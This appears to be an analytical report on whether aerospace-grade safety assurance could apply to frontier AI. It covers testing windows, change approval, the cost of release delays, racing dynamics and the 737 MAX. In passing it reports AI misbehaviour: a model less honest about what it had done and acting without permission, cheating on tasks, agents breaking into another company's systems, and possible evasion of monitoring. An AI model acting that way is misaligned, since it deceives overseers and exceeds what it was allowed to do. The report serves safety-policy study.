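| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days or less | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | System card |
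| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days | System card |

NASA's final testing therefore lasted at least eight times as long as the longest of these periods. The table omits tests of unpublished length and the developers' own tests, which can start earlier. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) also found that outsiders rarely get access more than a few weeks before launch.

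Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for testing most kinds of serious risk. Only GPT-5, which METR received four weeks before release, comes close. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) says that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods or repeat tests that went wrong. The AI testing group Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

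More time would not settle every question. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it tried to estimate how long a task, measured in hours of skilled human work, the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR trusted neither figure. METR also said that testing before release cannot show whether models are learning to evade a developer's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

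### A product that keeps changing

Configuration control suits a design that rarely changes, but an AI product changes continually. Its developer may retrain the model, reword its standing instructions, or alter the software that lets it use tools. OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. In September 2026 it launched GPT-6 Astra, followed later that month by two related models, Sol and Luna (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

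Changes outside the model can matter as much as retraining. METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max inside several programs that give the model its task and carry out its commands. With METR's own program, the model completed half of the tasks that take a person about 2 hours 40 minutes. In preliminary runs with OpenAI's Codex program, the task length at which it succeeded half the time was under one hour. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model and software.

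Outside testers also often examine a version that customers never receive. METR spent its week with GPT-4.5 testing an earlier version, and the AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. NASA's design certification review, by contrast, records the exact hardware and software the agency is approving.

A developer could freeze an approved product. Business customers can already stay on a dated version of some models, so freezing the weights is technically easy. Freezing the rest of the product would be harder and sometimes dangerous. OpenAI keeps a team on call day and night to deal with newly discovered ways around its safeguards. If fixes had to wait for a review board that met every eight days, as Apollo's did, those weaknesses would stay open longer. OpenAI also launched GPT-6 Astra with deliberately cautious safeguards and planned to adjust them as it learned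 how often they interrupted legitimate work. Strict configuration control would require a review of each adjustment.

### How aviation approves a change

A manufacturer can usually change a certified aircraft without repeating the whole certification. US rules class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major, and the manufacturer must show that the changed aircraft still complies with the rules. It can usually reuse its evidence for the areas the change does not affect. If a change is so extensive that almost everything needs investigating again, the aircraft needs a new certificate.

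When software changes, engineers carry out a *change impact analysis*, in which they trace everything that depends on the altered requirement or code and repeat the reviews and tests for those parts. If they change the amount of smoke that triggers the cargo-hold fire system, they must recheck the smoke sensor's input, the decision to release the extinguishing gas and the related crew warnings. They do not need to retest the cabin lighting if they can show that the fire system cannot interfere with it, for example by taking up memory or processor time that the lighting software needs.

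The method fails if people misjudge what a change affects. Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX as a changed version of an aircraft first certified in 1967. During development, it strengthened the software that could push the nose down. In 2019, after two MAX crashes had killed 346 people, The Seattle Times reported that the final version of the software could move the tail more than four times as far as stated in the safety analysis sent to the FAA.

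### Could a retrained model qualify?

METR's assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is the nearest AI parallel to approving a change. METR had already assessed GPT-5 and concluded that further small improvements were unlikely to pose certain catastrophic risks. For the newer model, it checked only whether the difference was small enough for that conclusion to hold. After two weeks, it judged the model a "low-risk incremental improvement".

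That judgement rested partly on OpenAI's assurances, for instance that it had not trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR assumed these were true without verifying them. The judgement covered only two dangers, AI greatly speeding up AI research and AI surviving independently of people. METR did not assess the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers and users intend. METR's approach works best for abilities, because they have followed a fairly steady trend and a tester can notice when a new model departs from it.

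Behaviour is less predictable. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model when it announced the coming release. Its intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was more capable, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and more willing to go ahead without the user's permission. A reviewer who had reused the evidence from GPT-6 Astra would have missed both problems.

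A retrained model should therefore count as a major change, because change impact analysis depends on links between requirements, code and tests, and nobody can trace which behaviours a change to the weights will affect. Other parts of the product could qualify for lighter treatment. If a developer retrained a model but left its access controls and test environment unchanged, it could reuse its existing evidence for them, as long as the new model was no better at breaking through them.

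Repeating tests is also faster for an AI developer than for an aircraft maker, because many copies of a model can run at once. The slow parts are investigating surprising results and designing tests for new abilities, and both depend on scarce specialists.

### The cost of delay

A simple formula gives the scale of the lost revenue:

cost of delay = months of delay × monthly revenue × share of revenue that depends on having a current model

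OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $3.3 billion a month. If 10 per cent of it depends on having a current model, a twelve-month delay costs:

12 × $3.3 billion × 0.10 ≈ $4 billion

At 30 per cent, the cost is about $12 billion, but both shares are assumptions. A casual user may not notice which model answers a question, but a company that buys AI for difficult programming may leave within weeks.

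| Delay | Cost at 10% | Cost at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One month | $0.3 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Three months | $1.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
| Six months | $2.0 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Nine months | $3.0 billion | $8.9 billion |
| Twelve months | $4.0 billion | $11.9 billion |

Even one month of delay at the lower share costs slightly more than Apollo's reliability specialists and the General Electric contract did in a year. A delay of six to nine months, as long as the Shuttle's final testing, would cost $2 billion to $9 billion, compared with at most $1 billion to verify a million lines of ordinary software. Time is likely to be the most expensive part of aerospace practice for a large developer, unless the developer tries to demonstrate failure rates near one in a billion.

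The formula does not work for very long delays, because the share would not stay at 10 or 30 per cent. In December 2026, a developer delayed by 54 months would be selling a model from June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and almost all its revenue would be at risk.

It also treats the delay as a single event. If every model spent an extra year in testing, the developer could still release one every two months by testing several at once, but each would be a year older at release than models are now. The loss of $4 billion to $12 billion would then recur every year. That is 5 to 14 per cent of OpenAI's annual costs at the third-quarter rate.

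If revenue would otherwise have doubled steadily during the year, the average month would be worth one and a half times as much, which raises the range further, to between $6 billion and $18 billion. But the lost profit would be smaller than the lost revenue, because customers who leave stop using expensive computing power.

Idle computing capacity could add billions of dollars to the cost. If OpenAI left a tenth of its $50 billion of compute for 2026 unused, it would waste $5 billion. A developer could avoid much of that waste by using the chips for testing or serving customers, but only if it had enough of that work ready.

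Whether investors would fund a delay is harder to estimate. At its third-quarter rate of loss, OpenAI would need more than $40 billion in outside funding to wait a year, even if its revenue held up. Investors might ask for better terms or refuse. The formula also omits the benefits that users would have to wait for, such as better medical research or cheaper software. Those losses fall on the public and do not appear in a developer's accounts. Most of the harm that a delay might prevent does not appear there either.

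### Delays that OpenAI has accepted

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments and monitoring. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that raising the company's security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no figure for the cost.

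According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release by several weeks. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cybersecurity.

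OpenAI decided on 28 September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, days or weeks before its planned release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI chose to work on later models instead and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

By the formula, waiting one to two months would have cost between $0.3 billion and $2 billion. The true loss was probably near the bottom of that range or below it, because GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and customers still had a current model. GPT-6.2 Astra followed about two months after GPT-6 Astra, which is OpenAI's usual interval between major releases. A developer with several models in preparation can abandon one fairly cheaply, whereas Boeing had no second capsule to use when Starliner's thrusters failed.

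OpenAI also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company acknowledged in November that stronger evidence requirements slow its releases, but said they give it more confidence to proceed.

These decisions are good evidence that a leading developer can tolerate delays of a few weeks, even several times in one season. But each delay fell roughly within the normal gap between releases, so they provide little evidence about whether it could tolerate a year-long delay.

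Releasing a model in stages can reduce the cost of a delay. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June 2026 the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access one customer at a time. If the customers who get early access provide half of the revenue at stake, the cost of delay falls by half. Early users also supply evidence about the model, but by the time that evidence arrives, any harm the model did to them or others has already happened.

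### Working while the model is in training

Assurance delays a release only by the work that remains once the model is finished. If the work takes twelve months and nine of them can overlap with development, the delay is three months instead of twelve, and its cost falls from $4–12 billion to $1–3 billion. Apollo relied on the same kind of early work to launch missions two months apart.

Engineers can write the requirements, build the test environment and verify the access controls before training starts, because these tasks do not depend on the final weights. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. The company describes full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of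 aviation will be difficult.

Outside testers can start earlier as well. In an *embedded assessment*, they work inside the company with access to its live systems. METR piloted the first in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Testers who already know the systems need less time to test the final model, just as NASA's Apollo specialists could explain faults quickly because they knew the equipment.

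Continuous checking uses computing power, however. OpenAI estimated in August that its expanded monitoring added about 20 per cent to the compute used to run the monitored models. At that rate, a developer would spend $200 million on monitoring for every $1 billion it spent running those models.

Evidence gathered early can also become outdated as training continues, so testers must examine the final model too. Any problem they find at that stage comes when it would disrupt the schedule most, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra.

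### Internal use before release

AI developers' employees often use a model before its public release, which gives the developer earlier evidence of how it behaves in realistic use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access.

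A developer that delays a model's public release can still use the model in its own research, so it might hold the model back from customers for six months and lose little technical progress.

The most important checks should be finished before the release date because, as METR notes, the dangers it studies can arise before a model reaches the public. The copy that employees use may have access to the internet and company systems, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing. NASA let two test pilots fly Crew Dragon before it was certified, but only after a formal review and with the pilots' agreement to take the risk, whereas people outside an AI company have not agreed to the risk of its internal tests.

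OpenAI has moved some of its checks earlier for this reason. It required GPT-6 Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use the model, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. If a developer had to complete aerospace-grade assurance before internal use, its researchers would also have to wait for the new model. That would slow work on every later model, a delay the formula does not measure.

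## Could one developer bear the cost if its rivals did not?

A developer that adopted aerospace-grade assurance alone would pay for the work and also lose sales to rivals that released sooner. If every developer adopted it, each would pay for the work and lose little else. In the illustrative case below, assurance costs a developer $5 billion if it acts alone and $1.5 billion if all developers adopt it. Civil aviation keeps the cost down with rules that bind every manufacturer. Boeing followed those rules with the 737 MAX, but competition still weakened its assurance.

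### Who pays in aerospace

Governments paid for the most expensive assurance in this comparison. NASA used cost-plus contracts for Apollo, under which the government reimburses a contractor's approved costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers paid for the tests NASA added after the Apollo 1 fire. Contractors have little reason to save money under these contracts. A fixed-price contract gives them a reason, but every extra test then reduces their profit, as Boeing found with Starliner.

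Airliner manufacturers pay for most of their own certification and recover the money from airlines, which recover it from passengers. The cost per aircraft can be small. Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the 737 MAX when the FAA certified it in 2017. A $41 million program like Harpia's, spread over those orders, would cost about $11,000 per aircraft. Moody's, a credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. Certifying a whole airliner costs far more than one such program, but manufacturers can spread that cost over their orders too.

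Boeing can include this cost in its prices because Airbus has to bear it too. In *Safety and commercial realities in an avionics application*, Kesseler and van de Sluis (1998) describe DO-178B as a worldwide "level playing field" for competing companies. They worked at the Dutch national aerospace laboratory on software that passes sensor readings to a pilot's displays, most of it classified as Level A.

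The laboratory's project also shows how companies compete within the rules. The customer wanted the product quickly, so the laboratory wrote the software requirements while the customer was still defining the system. The customer then kept changing the definition during design, coding and integration. The laboratory had to give up its plan for separate development and integration teams, and it delivered a first, limited version before any formal review with the customer or the certification authority. None of this broke the standard, which lets the developer choose the order of work.

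### A model of two companies

Suppose two AI developers of similar size, A and B, are each deciding whether to adopt a package of assurance work that delays releases by six months. The amounts below are illustrative, though the first two come from earlier estimates:

- The work costs $1 billion, the highest price for verifying a million lines of ordinary software.
- A company that is late alone loses $4 billion in sales, about the middle of the range for a six-month delay.
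- Its rival picks up $3 billion of those sales.
- If both companies are late, each loses only $0.5 billion, because customers have nowhere better to go.
- Each company's assurance saves both companies $1 billion in expected accident losses. An accident at one would cost the other customers too, and might bring new restrictions on both.

The table gives each company's gain or loss, in billions of dollars, compared with neither adopting.

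| | B adopts | B does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts** | A +0.5, B +0.5 | A −4, B +4 |
| **A does not adopt** | A +4, B −4 | A 0, B 0 |

A and B are each better off not adopting, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both adopted than if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A would adopt alone only if its own assurance saved it more than $5 billion. Under an enforced common rule, adoption pays for each company if their combined assurance saves it more than $1.5 billion.

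Most of the difference comes from the delay. If A did most of the work during training and released only one month late, it would lose $0.3 billion to $1 billion in sales instead of $4 billion. Acting alone would then cost A $1.3 billion to $2 billion, before counting savings from any accidents avoided. A rich developer could choose to bear that cost, and OpenAI has already accepted delays of several weeks without waiting for its rivals.

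### What a narrow lead allows

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme contest, in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI and only the winner matters. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

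A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ. To catch up, the second team must cut its safety to *s* − Δ, which is then its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it. It therefore stays out of the race only if:

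s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ ÷ *e*, its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.25 and full enmity (*e* = 1), its AI has a 25 per cent chance of success. Halving the enmity doubles that to 50 per cent.

Armstrong and his colleagues then average over all possible leads. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, so that the greatest possible lead equals the gain from dropping every precaution, the risk of disaster is:

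| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (*e* = 1) | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity (*e* = 0.5) | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities can also raise the risk. For two teams with full enmity and capabilities ranging up to 2, the risk is zero if nobody knows any team's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each team knows both. Rivals would still need openness about safety work in order to trust an agreement, and this result does not count against it.

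The percentages are not forecasts. The model fits a race to a decisive invention better than ordinary product releases, in which AI developers compete again every few months and a company that loses one round can win the next. Its main result still applies to a commercial leader, because a company with a short lead can delay only briefly without losing it.

Leads in AI are short. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer. If the leading closed developer spent six to nine months on final testing, as NASA did for the Shuttle, and nobody else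 slowed down, its product would be three to six months behind a model that customers could download.

Benchmarks may understate the lead in some areas. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reports a gap about twice as long for cybersecurity. Customers also pay for support and convenience, so many would stay with a slightly older product. But the gaps between the leading closed developers are even smaller. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both released their latest major models in November.

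### Why aviation has mostly avoided a race to the bottom

Competition doesn't always reduce safety. In 2020 Will Hunt studied how the aviation industry was adopting AI, partly by interviewing people who worked in it. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) reports that Hunt found a gentle race to the top and little evidence that competitive pressure would override safety. Companies invested in testing voluntarily, and they used AI first for less critical jobs such as planning routes and predicting maintenance needs.

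The industry also discourages companies from competing over safety, because any accident makes passengers more afraid of flying in general. When Airbus ran an advertisement implying that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, many airlines objected and Airbus withdrew it. Manufacturers share information about their mistakes for the same reason.

Some of these conditions are missing in AI. An air crash is public and investigators can usually find its cause, while an AI model's failure may go unnoticed or affect only one customer. Aviation also had strict rules before it began using AI, so Hunt's findings are about companies that already could not sell uncertified products.

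Hunt found military aviation even more cautious about automation than commercial aviation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) instead predicts a race to the bottom for general-purpose models in military use. It argues that AI developers have replaced established safety methods and terms with vague alternatives that speed up adoption and lower the required level of safety. If so, a rule that requires only "safety testing" would not burden every company equally, because each could decide what the term meant.

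### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX is a good test of whether common rules are enough, because Boeing and Airbus both had to satisfy the same authorities. The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, but the Transportation Department's auditor later confirmed several of its main findings.

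In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines promised up to 15 per cent better fuel efficiency. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that Boeing would probably design a new small aircraft instead of putting new engines on the 737. Then American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August 2011 Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated that the updated 737 would cost about $3 billion to develop, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft ($4 billion and $14 billion in 2025 prices).

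Boeing also promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would not need simulator training. Its contract with Southwest Airlines would have cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, or about $560 million in 2025 prices.

This promise affected the design and what Boeing told the regulator. Managers rejected an extra check on airspeed readings, partly because it might have required simulator training. In 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS, the software that could push the nose down, as an addition to an existing system because they feared that calling it new would bring "a greater certification and training impact". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012 a Boeing test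 pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result "catastrophic".

The FAA had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees called authorised representatives. At least four of them knew about the simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing's rules also did not protect them well. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered said they felt undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

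Yet Boeing had no legal duty to pass on the test result, and a review the FAA drafted after the first crash found no breach of FAA regulations. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. It also found that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that the delegation system did not make Boeing's representatives independent enough.

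In December 2018, between the two crashes, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not correct MCAS. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the correction, and the second crash came three months later. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that even after the FAA grounded the fleet, Boeing inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

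By January 2020 Boeing expected the 737 MAX crisis to cost $18.6 billion, or about $23 billion in 2025 prices. FlightGlobal divides the estimate into $8.3 billion in compensation for airlines, $6.3 billion in higher production costs and $4 billion for shutting down the production line and slowly restarting it. Boeing (2020) expected to record most of the $4 billion that year. According to CBS News, the total included $100 million for a victims' fund but nothing for lawsuits by the victims' families.

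The total was about 40 times the most that Boeing could have owed Southwest, and more than twice what Boeing had saved by not designing a new aircraft. Covering it would have taken the profit on at least 1,200 aircraft. In hindsight, safer choices would have cost Boeing much less, but the decision-makers faced more immediate incentives. The programme's leaders kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and after the first flight Boeing gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options as thanks for keeping to the schedule.

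Common rules prevented both manufacturers from selling uncertified aircraft, but the two could still compete over how little new certification and training a design would need. Similar rules for AI would have the same weakness if a developer could present a new model as a minor revision, withhold alarming results, or choose and pay the people who checked its work.

### What society should pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates what the public should pay to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. US regulators typically value preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per head.

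The right amount to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones, an economist at Stanford, derives this rule for the best share of national income to spend:

share ÷ (1 − share) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Value of life is the worth of a person's remaining years, measured in years of consumption. With low values for all three, the result is:

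0.01 × 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 per cent

That is more than $500 billion a year for the United States. Jones then ran ten million simulations with different assumptions, varying the risk of extinction from 0 to 2 per cent. The average best share was 8.1 per cent of national income, even though these simulations gave no weight to future generations. The best share was zero in a third of them, because the risk was too small or spending did too little to reduce it. Jones concludes that it is easy to justify spending $100 billion, a third of 1 per cent of national income.

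That $100 billion is more than either Anthropic or OpenAI would spend in total in a year at its third-quarter rate. It would cover all useful ways to reduce the risk, and aerospace practices are only one of them. Nobody has measured how much those practices would reduce the risk. The result supports spending much more on safety in general, but it doesn't show that Level A verification is a good use of the money.

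The public has a much larger incentive than a developer to remove the same risk. If 340 million Americans would each pay $100,000 to remove a 1 per cent risk of death, together they would pay $34 trillion. For a company worth an illustrative $1 trillion, a 1 per cent risk of losing everything is an expected loss of $10 billion, about 1/3,400 of that amount. Its managers and investors would also die, but the company's accounts do not include that loss.

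Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. A tax of about 14 per cent on the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026 would raise $100 billion, if the companies did not cut their spending in response. Every buyer would pay a chip tax at the same rate, so it would not put any developer at a disadvantage to its competitors. But the research it funded would not make any developer test its own models more carefully.

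### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a company pay for more of the harm it causes, so in the two-company model it raises the amount A saves by avoiding its own accidents. Adopting assurance alone pays once it saves A $5 billion a year. If assurance cut A's yearly chance of a major accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, an accident would have to cost A $125 billion to produce that saving. That is most of the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had available in September 2026.

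Courts can also make it costly for companies to ignore a rival's good practice. *Catastrophic Liability* explains that US courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which may be stricter than what was common. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent because the tug had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. If one AI developer showed that independent checking was affordable and prevented accidents, a court might hold its rivals to the same standard. That would reduce the advantage rivals gain by skipping the checks, but only after someone had suffered harm and won a case.

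Insurance can reward assurance earlier, because an insurer that charged less for well-assured systems would give a developer part of the benefit every year, whether or not an accident happened. In the nuclear industry, insurers, credit-rating agencies and courts increasingly consider how well operators manage risk, not only whether they obey the rules. However, insurers have no long record of AI accidents on which to base such prices, and at first they might exclude the largest risks from coverage.

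Liability is weakest for the worst outcomes, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with a milder form of this problem by capping nuclear operators' liability at the insurance available to the industry. *Catastrophic Liability* recommends capping AI developers' liability in return for certification. A cap would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also reduce what they lose in a disaster, so certification would have to require enough extra care to compensate.

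### The 2026 proposals for common limits

Several leaders of AI companies have asked for rules that would also bind their rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the most detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under his plan, frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their companies, and the government could block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but under his plan developers would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

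A company with OpenAI's revenue would lose about $0.7 billion to $3 billion in sales if it released two to three months late and its rivals did not. If everyone waited, most of those customers would have nowhere else to go. However, the wait in Amodei's plan applies to internal use, so it would mainly slow research.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) describes another plan, proposed by OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This resembles the levels of DO-178C. The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model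 capable and is easy to manipulate. Kaplan also expects that using perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its score.

*AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, because established developers can afford fixed costs that would ruin smaller ones. A $1 billion assurance bill would be a small part of Anthropic's yearly costs but more than twice what MiniMax spent in 2025. However, Amodei's plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training, which a company seeking only protection from competitors would be unlikely to want. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage to large firms by applying the strictest duties only to the most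 capable models.

Foreign rivals are a more serious difficulty. An American rule would not bind the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and a 90-day wait is about as long as American companies' lead over it. Aviation authorities can keep unapproved foreign aircraft off their airlines' routes. A government could similarly forbid companies to use uncertified AI models, but it could not easily stop individuals from downloading them. A national rule could therefore protect a developer's sales to large businesses better than its technical lead. An international agreement would protect both if each country could check that the others complied.

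Enforcement matters even within one country or bloc. In the two-company model, a company that breaks the rule while its rival obeys gains $3.5 billion more than it would by complying, so the expected penalty must exceed that. The European Union can fine AI providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For OpenAI, 3 per cent of a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate is $1.2 billion, which would not deter the company in the model even if it were certain to be caught. The EU can also restrict a product's sale, which is a stronger threat.

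A voluntary agreement would have no such penalty, and rivals that agreed to hold back products might also break competition law. Legislation avoids both problems, but the MAX shows that it works only if regulators have enough staff and independence to use their powers.

### Could customers' trust pay for it?

A developer could do the assurance work alone and recover the cost if customers would pay more for a well-assured model. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that thorough safety documentation gives responsible companies a competitive advantage, and that strict requirements helped aviation innovate by making legal liability more predictable. Hunt likewise expected companies that paid for testing early to be able to sell AI in safety-critical markets that others could not enter.

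If each extra dollar of sales left Anthropic 42 cents after compute costs, as its average dollar did in the third quarter of 2026, the company would need $2.4 billion in extra revenue to pay for $1 billion of assurance work, or 3 per cent of its yearly revenue at the October rate. Recovering the full $5 billion cost of adopting alone with a six-month delay would be much harder.

Business customers have good reason to care about failures. Airlines lost heavily when the MAX was grounded. Southwest reportedly lost about $2.3 million a day, or $67,000 for each of its 34 MAX aircraft. A bank or hospital that built its work around one AI model would have similar losses if the developer had to withdraw the model.

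Before the 737 MAX crashes, Southwest had negotiated a discount that would apply if its pilots needed more training. It could easily see what training would cost, but it had no way to know what Boeing's simulator tests had shown. AI customers are in much the same position. They can compare prices and abilities in an afternoon but cannot tell how carefully a developer looked for rare failures. A certificate from an independent body would help them tell, but it would gain a developer customers only if they cared enough about rare failures to accept an older or more expensive model.
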